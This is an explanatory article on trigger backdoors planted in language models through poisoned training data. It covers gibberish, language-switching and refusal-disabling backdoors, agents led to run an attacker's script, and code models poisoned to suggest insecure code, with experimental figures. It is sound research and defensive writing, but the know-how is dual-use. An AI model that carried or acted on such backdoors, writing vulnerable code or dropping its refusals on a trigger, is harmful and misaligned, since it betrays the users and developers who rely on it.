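# Trigger backdoors planted by data poisoning in language models: vulnerable code, data leaks, disabled safety refusals and gibberish

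## How poisoned training data plants a hidden trigger

A large language model is a program that learns to write by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts its training text well. Data poisoning means tampering with that text to change the model's behaviour. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input meets a certain condition. That condition is the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like an untampered one, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

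Researchers have planted backdoors that make a model write insecure code, leak private data or answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Many other backdoors just make the model produce gibberish. These are usually called denial-of-service backdoors, because the model is useless while the trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues ran what were then the largest poisoning experiments on web-scale training. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the model any further. They left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. If they do, the harmful backdoors are harder to plant than results about gibberish suggest.

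Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. When a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question. Anyone trying to find the phrase by testing the model would have to guess it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

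### The training stages and who supplies the data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model sees text gathered mostly from the web, and training adjusts its weights to make each next token more probable. The text comes from people who publish online, owners of private collections and whoever generates synthetic text. The AI company Anthropic describes the data behind its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens, which is too much for anyone to read. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call pretraining datasets unverifiable to some degree because of their size, and cite an estimate that an outsider could alter 6.5% of English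 Wikipedia.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training, which turns the raw text predictor into an assistant or an agent (a model that takes actions such as running commands). It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model requests paired with good answers and the model learns to imitate the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this data as low in quantity and high in quality. It often comes from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, but that few people have studied how feasible this is.

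In preference training, annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then either train a separate reward model to predict those marks or train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. The data can come from many annotators, and a developer can't vouch for every one of them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check might test whether a command did what the task required. At this stage, suppliers mainly contribute tasks and checks rather than text for the model to imitate. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put models through all four stages to build a command-line agent, a process that is a reasonable small-scale version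 of current practice.

Attackers face a trade-off between poisoning post-training data and poisoning pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues argue that access to post-training data allows stronger attacks but is harder to get, because companies curate that data heavily and often check it by hand. Pretraining data is easier to reach because anyone can publish on the web, but a backdoor planted there has to survive all the clean training that follows, which researchers call persistence. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) drops the usual assumption of a single attacker with a fixed budget and considers several attackers who poison the data at different stages, one after another.

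### Phrase triggers and context triggers

*Sequential Data Poisoning* defines the attack using a transformation *T* that adds the trigger to an ordinary input *x*. The attacker pairs the result with an output *y* of their choosing, so the training data contains poisoned pairs (*T*(*x*), *y*) alongside clean ones. A model that fits both has to treat *T*(*x*) differently from *x*, and that difference is the backdoor.

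*T* determines who must act to activate the backdoor once the model is in use. A phrase trigger is a fixed string that someone has to put into the model's input. The attacker may type it as a user or plant it on a web page that an agent will read. The string is normally rare. Vassilev and colleagues include rarity in their definition of a trojan, another word for a backdoor, because a common trigger would go off in normal use and raise suspicion.

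A context trigger is a situation, or a piece of ordinary text, in the victim's own input. Hu and colleagues tested a text trigger of this kind alongside a rare string. Because a user's request can contain the trigger without the attacker's help, nobody has to plant anything after training, and the attacker needs no access to the victim's machine. However, the attacker can't control when the payload is set off or by whom, since anyone whose input contains the same text may set it off.

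Triggers of the same form can be either phrase triggers or context triggers. *Security of Language Models for Code*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), lists variable names, snippets of code and words in comments as possible triggers. A variable name is a phrase trigger if it is a bizarre one that the attacker must sneak into a file, but a context trigger if most programmers would choose it for the task at hand.

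Some payloads suit one kind of trigger better than the other. A person who wants forbidden answers will type a phrase to get them, but a programmer won't type one to get insecure code. The attacker must therefore either get the phrase into the programmer's files or rely on context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners could put a trigger for gibberish on their pages to stop models from making use of the text.

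### Early history: image classifiers

Backdoors of this kind predate chatbots. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a road-sign detector that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs. They assumed the attacker was a contractor the victim had hired to train the model. On clean images, the detector's average accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of an untampered detector's. A few months later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed the attacker could only add examples to the training set. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough to make a face-recognition system identify images containing the trigger as a chosen person more than 90% of the time. In one demonstration, the trigger was a particular pair of reading glasses,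 and a different pair did not work.

### Similar attacks that are not data-poisoning backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer meant to restrict. It exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, and the attacker may have to search for wording that works. A backdoor that disables refusals has the same effect, and Vassilev and colleagues describe this sort of trigger as a universal jailbreak. However, the attacker planted the backdoor beforehand and so already knows the trigger.

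Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. The attacker adds instructions that override those of the application's designer, either directly as the user or indirectly through a document or web page that the model reads on someone else's behalf. The injected text has to convey what the attacker wants done, which a filter can look for. A backdoor trigger can be meaningless, because the model learned the response to it in training. It may still be delivered in the same way as an injection. Hu and colleagues tested their phrase trigger by embedding it in material an agent encounters at work, such as a ticket or a log.

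Hidden instructions in a customised chatbot can look even more like a backdoor. The bot's builder writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the application places ahead of the user's messages in each conversation, usually out of sight. A dishonest builder could use it to make the bot recommend one shop whenever a user asks about shoes. The user could not distinguish this from a context trigger, but the rule is in the prompt rather than the model. Deleting the rule removes the behaviour, and the same model does not have it in another application.

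An attacker who controls the model itself can change the weights directly instead of poisoning the data. The contractor in Gu and colleagues' scenario could do this, even setting weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues assume a far weaker attacker, who can insert documents up to a fixed limit but does not know the model's architecture, cannot choose the order of the training data, and has no control over post-training. This difference matters to defenders because Khilar points to proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights, and all of those proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly.

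Some data poisoning has no trigger. Besides three backdoors, Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs and slanted preferences, for example that California is larger than Texas, or that one company's printers are better than another's. Any user who asks about the topic may get the distorted answer, so this kind of poisoning reaches more people than a backdoor does, and anyone who thinks to check the topic can catch it.

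### Measuring a backdoor

Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, which is the same measure for tests containing a string similar but not identical to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be high.

Suppose a tester runs 800 prompts through a model with a gibberish backdoor. The figures are invented.

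| Input | Tests | Gibberish | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | 184 | 16 |
| Without the trigger | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| With a string resembling the trigger | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The attack success rate is 184 out of 200, or 92%. Clean accuracy is 495 out of 500, or 99%, and near-trigger accuracy is 70 out of 100, or 70%. The backdoor is effective but imprecise. Strings that resemble the trigger set it off 30% of the time, so a defender searching for the trigger can activate the backdoor without finding the exact string. Even with 99% clean accuracy, a service that handled a million ordinary requests a day would return gibberish about 10,000 times a day, and users would complain.

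Comparing figures from different studies needs care because they define success differently. Souly and colleagues count an untriggered output as clean if the payload is absent. Khilar also requires the answer to be correct, and gets about 88%. Poisoning did not change that figure, so it is not a sign that the backdoor activates without its trigger. The useful comparison is always with an unpoisoned model, and this applies to attack success too. If an unpoisoned model already writes insecure code in 35% of tests, a rate of 40% in a poisoned model is weak evidence of a backdoor.

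Hu and colleagues' headline results count a prompt as a success if the payload appears in at least one of 32 tries. They reason that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one hit. That is a sensible way to think about the danger, but it can turn a low success rate per try into a high overall rate. If each try had an independent 5% chance of producing the payload, the chance of at least one hit in 32 would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

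Some payloads, such as gibberish, have no natural yes-or-no test. Researchers count text as gibberish when its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model, exceeds a chosen threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 100. Perplexity above that roughly means that the model used to measure it gave the average token a probability below 1%.

### Poison rate and poison count

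Researchers report the amount of poison as either a poison rate, the share of all training data that is poisoned, or a poison count, the number of poisoned documents or examples. Converting between the two requires the size of the dataset and the length of a typical poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. Poisoning 0.1% of that dataset would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. They planted a gibberish backdoor in the model with only 250 documents, which came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the dataset.

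The same poisoning rate can mean very different amounts of work for the attacker. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the minimum that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5, a rate of 0.1% means 10 billion poisoned tokens, or nearly six million documents of the same length. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, it means ten examples. If an attack's success depends on the rate, larger training sets make the attacker's job harder. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, the extra clean data offers little protection, and a larger web crawl gives the attacker more places to leave the same few documents.

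## Gibberish on a trigger phrase

A denial-of-service backdoor makes a language model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears in its input. The name comes from network security, where a denial-of-service attack takes a website offline without stealing anything.

A newspaper could use a gibberish backdoor to stop chatbots from summarising its articles, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Many assistants answer questions by searching the web and copying the pages they find into the model's input. Once the backdoor was in the model, the newspaper could put the trigger phrase on every page, and an assistant that retrieved one would return nonsense. Anthropic describes the same use in a summary of the experiments it ran with Souly and colleagues. This protection would be fragile, and harder to achieve than a saboteur's aim of embarrassing a company once. The newspaper would have to get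 its poison into each model's training data in advance, and a developer who noticed the phrase could delete it from retrieved pages.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

Zhang and colleagues introduced this pretraining attack in 2024. They trained models of every size on the same amount of data, so a given poison rate always meant the same number of poisoned examples. Their results therefore could not show whether the rate or the number mattered.

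Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich separated them in October 2025. They pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. The largest model therefore trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

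The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, to test the effect of more clean text at a fixed model size. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, and 24 configurations with the three poison counts. The team trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

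### Measuring gibberish with perplexity

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probability that a language model gave each token of a text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token probability *pᵢ*, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A text has a perplexity of 20 if each token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 400 if each had a probability of 1 in 400. Gibberish has high perplexity because random tokens are hard to predict.

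Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text twice, once with the excerpt unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end. They measured the attack's success as the difference in average perplexity between the two sets of continuations. The subtraction is needed because small models write less predictable text even without the trigger. In that condition, the 600-million-parameter models had perplexities between about 25 and 50, while the two largest stayed under 30.

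The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly deteriorated by then. They judged this by eye, but the exact threshold matters little because the successful attacks ended with increases above 200. A more serious drawback is that an average doesn't show how many of the 300 continuations turned into gibberish. These results are therefore not attack success rates and can't be compared directly with the percentages that other studies report.

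### 250 documents worked at every size

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size.

The 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data (420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000) and 0.00016% of the largest's. The final column below gives approximate values from the chart in Anthropic's summary.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Perplexity increase late in training |
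|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack did not get weaker from the top row to the bottom, even though the poison rate fell almost 22-fold. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison.

The timing of the change is better evidence than the final scores. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, a model halfway through training had been trained on about half of them. With 250 poisoned documents, the three larger models began to produce gibberish when training was roughly 45% to 60% complete, after about 110 to 150 of those documents. With 500, all four sizes began to change at 20% to 25%, after 100 to 125. Doubling the number of poisoned documents roughly halved the training needed before the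 change. The smallest model was slower in the 250-document runs, changing at about 75% of training, after nearly 190 poisoned documents.

The extra clean data may have failed to protect the larger models because it does little to dilute the poison, or because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data help distinguish these explanations, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. The gibberish appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents in those runs too, so dilution itself seems to have little effect, at least for the two smaller models.

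"Near-constant" is the right description of the number of poisoned documents needed. Souly and colleagues tested only three counts and found that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The number needed could therefore rise slowly with scale and still stay within that range for all the model sizes they tested.

### Why the poison count became the number to watch

One person can write and publish 250 web pages. Large models had looked safe because earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, typically 0.1%. That would take about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

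When an attack uses a small, fixed number of poisoned documents, such as 250, a defender has to find them among hundreds of millions of clean ones. Filtering can still work very well against such an attack, since a filter that removes 99% of the poison would leave two or three of the 250 documents, compared with 1,550 of 155,000. Anthropic concludes that developers need defences that work at scale even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant.

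Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it may seem, because their main difficulty was always getting their pages into the training set, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This is plausible, but the experiments spread the poison over hundreds of separate documents in random positions, so they did not test whether one very long page would have the same effect.

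### A second behaviour: switching from English to German

Gibberish is an odd behaviour to generalise from, because most attackers would want the model to do something specific rather than produce incoherent text. Souly and colleagues therefore ran further pretraining experiments with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German.

The researchers would ideally have used a backdoor that disables refusals. But a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful prompt with harmful text whether or not a trigger is present. Nobody can detect such a backdoor until safety training is over, so each test would have required a complete pretraining run followed by post-training. An unprompted change of language is abnormal at every stage of training and easy to judge objectively, and a model does not get a higher score just for being more capable.

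To keep costs down, the team started these models from a half-trained copy of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model instead of training from scratch. Pythia is an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. The team varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far, whatever the rate. The simplest formula that fit the results well had no term for dataset size, but the team warns that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

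In another test, they trained three copies of the model on the same burst of poisoned data. The copies came from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, the middle and almost the end. All three acquired the backdoor equally quickly, although the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. The poisoning left clean accuracy intact, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, meaning that phrases resembling the trigger sometimes also set off the switch. A poisoned model's scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning.

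In the burst experiment, the attack became strong after four batches of 1,024 poisoned examples each, or about 4,100 examples rather than 250. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes between one update of its weights and the next. Some of the difference comes from the experiment's design. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because the number of separate updates matters as well as the number of examples. So the figure is not a fair measure of how much harder German is to implant than gibberish. The experiment does support the claim that, for a given behaviour and way of delivering the poison, the amount of clean data makes little difference.

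### What the experiments leave open

Both behaviours are low-stakes, since answers in German or nonsense are a nuisance that the user can spot at once. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoors that insert vulnerable code or bypass safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team's fine-tuning tests on refusals also suggested that success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but those tests started with a model already trained as an assistant.

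The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Anthropic gives a minimum of 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5, about 38 times as many. In that much data, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%. The trend across the four model sizes gives no reason to expect the attack to fail at that scale, but the extrapolation is long. The separate test of clean data also covered only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, in the two smaller models.

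Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish at the end of pretraining and did not then turn those models into assistants. Their 72 runs show that a backdoor can get in, but not whether it would survive the post-training that chatbots go through before release. They list this as an open question, yet Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as showing that these backdoors survive post-training.

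### Larger models and other payloads

Some evidence comes from a larger model. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, planted two language-switching triggers during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the version with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time in the versions with 8 and 24 billion. The largest version is nearly twice the size of any model in the gibberish experiments. However, the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about 100 times as many as 250, so the result doesn't show whether 250 would be enough for a model that large. One of the two triggers may also be less reliable than those figures suggest. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of how the backdoor works inside the 8-billion-parameter version,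 excluded the German trigger after inconsistent results and attributed the problem to the small amount of German in the training data.

The most direct challenge comes from the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues built in 2026. The poisoning was meant to make the agents produce a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. With 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, finished agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters never produced the command, even with 32 tries per prompt. With 2,500 documents, the attack's highest success rate was 1.4%.

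If the number of poisoned documents needed were constant, different models given the same number should also show similar results. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a phrase trigger, the success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the poison count nor the poison rate explains that pattern, but chance might, because each figure comes from a single run. When the same team repeated a more heavily poisoned 4-billion-parameter run with three seeds, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

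The comparison with gibberish is loose in other ways. For the models with 250 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues report success rates only after post-training, which may have removed a backdoor. Their documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, as implied by the poison rates they report. Together, 250 of them held roughly 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poisoned text in the gibberish runs. The result is good evidence that 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor, but it does not undermine the finding that the number needed for gibberish stays about the same as models grow.

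### Is it really only the count?

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the poisoned and clean data separately and repeat each run. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 such experiments with a backdoor that adds a hidden action to an agent's work. The number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, predicted whether the model learned the backdoor. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the training set. These results support the general pattern but put the threshold for an agent's behaviour well above 250, although fine-tuning examples and pretraining documents are different units. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than in the gibberish experiments.

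Pallakonda and colleagues also found that attack success near the threshold depends heavily on the random seed. Four runs on the same data mixture, differing only in seed, ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. One failed run with a small poison count is therefore weak evidence that the count is too low.

Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for one mentioned the same name. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, with requests that mentioned other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never otherwise.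 When they instead used 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues propose that clean examples of the same task help the model separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the task. If every training example contains the trigger, nothing in the data distinguishes the two. A web-scale corpus is full of text without the trigger, so pretraining may already provide all the contrast an attacker needs. That would fit with the weak effect of dilution in the gibberish runs. The researchers still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

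There is still no mathematical explanation for the near-constant count. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solve a toy model, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. They ask how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must shift an input, when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron can only combine fixed features of its input, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth then requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times.

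That helps to explain why a small fraction of poisoned data can have a large effect on networks that learn their own features. It does not predict that the attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. The toy model assumes unlimited data and includes only the fraction that is poisoned, and lowering that fraction always makes the attack somewhat harder. The poison rate fell 22-fold between the smallest and largest gibberish models, and under the second formula the trigger would need to be about twice as strong to compensate. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and did not see the attack weaken.

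The poison rate still matters for damage to a model's ordinary writing, with no trigger involved. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned and clean models on the same clean text and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poison rate and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. The study used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and did not measure attack success. But an attacker who wants to make a model worse for everyone apparently has to add more poison as the dataset grows, unlike one who wants gibberish only after a single phrase.

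## Vulnerable code on a trigger

Gibberish is obvious to the user, but insecure code can run, pass its tests and do what the programmer wanted while containing a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit months later. Programmers use code models largely for completion, where the model suggests what comes next based on the file so far.

### How the programmer's own file becomes the trigger

A completion tool builds its prompt from code the programmer has already written, which is unlikely to contain a phrase the attacker invented. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poison with Style* that an attacker who relies on such a phrase would have to alter the victim's files or the tool's prompt template, which is impractical and takes considerable resources.

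With a context trigger, the attacker instead picks a point where programmers make a security decision, such as choosing an encryption mode, and poisons the training data so that the model suggests an insecure option there.

Attackers can use phrase triggers in code too, but the program must still run with the trigger in it. Some therefore hide the trigger in code that never executes, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

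Context triggers have a drawback for the attacker because they also occur in clean data. If the trigger is a decision about encryption, for example, the model also trains on clean files in which most programmers chose a safe option, and these examples counteract the poison. An invented phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so nothing in the clean data contradicts them.

### The first attack on code completion

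*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) gave the first demonstration and appeared at a security conference in 2021. The team attacked two code-completion models. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with just over 100 million parameters. The commercial tool Deep TabNine was based on the same design. The other was Pythia, an older type of neural network that Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor. It is unrelated to the Pythia models in the German-switching experiments. The team trained both on 2,800 popular Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub.

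They tried to make the models suggest three mistakes:

- **ECB mode.** This way of encrypting data handles each block separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and reveal patterns in the original.
- **SSLv3.** This is an obsolete protocol for secure connections, and someone who intercepts the traffic can steal passwords from it. In Python, its name differs by one character from that of the usual safe option.
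- **Too few hashing rounds.** Programs turn a password into an encryption key by scrambling it repeatedly. The usual advice is at least 1,000 rounds, because fewer make it cheaper to guess passwords.

Programmers already make all three mistakes, so the suggestions would not look out of place. Two of the three real projects the team used as case studies were misusing cryptography before any attack.

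Some of the attacks targeted everyone who used the model. Others targeted a single project, which the model could recognise by text that recurs in the project's files, such as a copyright notice or the name of a module that nearly all the files import. Fewer people see the bad suggestion in a narrow attack, so fewer might report it.

### Data poisoning and direct tampering

Schuster and colleagues put the insecure suggestions into the models in two ways, which require different levels of access. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add files to projects that the model's developer will collect for training. This is fairly easy, since developers often choose projects by their number of stars on GitHub. About 600 stars were enough to rank among the top 5,000 Python projects, and several services sold them. In model poisoning, the attacker trains a finished model further on malicious files.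 That requires control of the model, which a plugin maker or a company hosting the training might have.

The paper's best-known results come from tampering. According to its summary of contributions, the attack raised the share of tests in which ECB was the first suggestion from 0% to 73% in a targeted project, and from 0% to 100% when it aimed at everyone. The table gives the share of tests in which GPT-2 suggested the insecure option first.

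| Attack on GPT-2 | ECB | SSLv3 | Too few rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2–4% | under 1% |
| Data poisoning, aimed at everyone | 100% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| Tampering, aimed at everyone | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Data poisoning, aimed at one project: inside it | 49.5% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Data poisoning, aimed at one project: elsewhere | 22.0% | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| Tampering, aimed at one project: inside it | 73.6% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
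| Tampering, aimed at one project: elsewhere | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

When the attack targeted everyone, data poisoning worked almost as well as tampering, except on the number of rounds. It was much worse at singling out one project. The insecure option came first in 38% to 50% of tests inside the project and in 22% to 25% outside it, so developers elsewhere would have seen it regularly. Tampering did not spread the insecure suggestions to other projects, and even made SSLv3 less common there than in the original model. A dishonest supplier could therefore target one company much more precisely than an outsider who could only publish code.

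The data-poisoning figures for single projects are also less reliable than the others, since each comes from only three projects. Schuster and colleagues also used a lot of poison, with at least 800 malicious files for each attack on everyone. For each attack on a single project through GPT-2's training data, they used 3,000 insecure files and 3,000 safe ones for contrast.

The attack's success depended on the model and on the mistake it tried to plant. In Pythia, data poisoning never made ECB the first suggestion. With SSLv3, the attack succeeded in 39.5% of tests when it targeted everyone. When it targeted one project, it succeeded in 96.7% of tests on that project and 11.7% of tests elsewhere.

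All of these figures count first suggestions. The team also recorded how often the insecure option was among the top five, which is what an editor typically displays. That measure is of little use for ECB, because ECB was already in GPT-2's top five in every test before the attack.

Data poisoning barely changed overall accuracy. On ordinary completions, the correct answer was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before the attack and 92.6% to 92.9% afterwards. Pythia stayed at about 88.5%. Tampering usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, a developer who checked only the overall score would have missed a larger drop close to the trigger. When a programmer used other features of the same connection library, the data-poisoned models' first suggestion was right 29% of the time on average, down from 41%.

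### TrojanPuzzle and less visible poison

The poisoned files in these first attacks contained insecure code in plain sight, so a developer could run a security scanner over the training data and delete whatever it flagged. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, tested whether poison that is harder to find still works. They compared three forms:

- openly insecure code, as in the earlier attack;
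- a less visible form that standard scanners ignore, although a text search for the insecure code would still find it;
- TrojanPuzzle itself, in which no training file contains the complete insecure code, so that a search for it fails as well.

The team fine-tuned two of Salesforce's CodeGen models, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they poisoned 160 of the 80,000 training files (0.2%). Those 160 files were near-copies of ten originals.

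Each attack targeted one of four vulnerabilities. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Path traversal lets a visitor read files outside the permitted folder. Unsafe deserialisation lets code hidden in a data file run when the file is loaded, and SQL injection lets text typed into a form run as a database command. In each case, the trigger was the kind of file in which a programmer has to choose between a safe and an unsafe way to do the same task.

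For each vulnerability, the researchers took 40 real files that the model had not seen and cut each one off just before the safe code to make a prompt. A prompt counted as a success only if at least one of the model's first ten completions contained the attacker's particular insecure code. The table gives the results for the smaller model, averaged over the four vulnerabilities and three stages of fine-tuning.

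| Form of poison | Insecure code in at least 1 of 10 completions | In at least 1 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly insecure | 41.88% | 56.88% |
| Less visible | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| Least visible (TrojanPuzzle) | 20.42% | 38.54% |

Each percentage covers 480 tests (40 prompts × 4 vulnerabilities × 3 stages). The results for ten completions therefore correspond to 201, 198 and 98 successes. The first two forms differ by only three successes, so hiding the poison from standard scanners made almost no difference to the attack's success rate.

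These figures are the shares of prompts that produced insecure code at least once, so the share of completions that are insecure must be lower. If every completion had the same chance of being insecure, a figure of 41.88% in ten tries would imply a chance of about 5% per completion. At that rate, about 93% of prompts would produce the insecure code at least once in 50 tries, but only 56.88% did. The insecure completions must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts. A programmer working on one of those files runs a much higher risk than 5% per completion, while many others run almost none.

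The least visible form did about half as well as the others on ten completions. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to a harder learning task, since the model must work out the missing part of the insecure code instead of copying an example. The attack also works only if the programmer's own file contains certain ordinary text. Still, its 20.42% is clearly above the unpoisoned model's 3.75% on the same measure, averaged over the four vulnerabilities. An attacker who fears a search of the training data might well accept the lower score because this form is harder to spot.

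### More clean data, a bigger model and rarer mistakes

Aghakhani and colleagues also doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files without adding poison, which halved the poison rate to 0.1%. The three success rates became 36.25%, 34.79% and 20.0%, a small drop. This fits what Souly and colleagues later found with gibberish backdoors, that the poison count matters more than the rate. For path traversal, Aghakhani and colleagues increased the set to 240,000 files and saw no significant difference.

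The larger model was slightly harder to poison. With 80,000 files, its rates were 35.42%, 34.58% and 18.54%. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger code models are easier to poison.

The type of vulnerability mattered more than either. Cross-site scripting was the hardest to plant, and the researchers think this is because the insecure code they wanted was rare. It occurred seven times in the 18,310 projects they had collected, compared with 504 times for path traversal and 87 for deserialisation, where the attacks worked best.

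Competition from safe code might also play a part. The team searched part of the data and found 1,345 files with the safe choice for cross-site scripting but only 88 for path traversal. They also found 862 for deserialisation, where the attacks did well, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

Poisoning left the models' general ability about the same. Perplexity on 10,000 clean files did not rise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smaller poisoned models solved 14.63% within 50 tries, compared with 17.68% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The larger poisoned models did better than their clean counterpart, at about 34.5% against 31.71%. Each gap is about five problems and could easily be due to chance.

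None of these experiments measured whether a programmer would accept the insecure suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that programmers do little vetting of suggested code, and cite a user study in which people with a code assistant wrote more vulnerabilities than people without one. The study supports that assumption in general, but it did not measure how often programmers would catch these particular flaws.

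### CodeBreaker and the limits of disguise

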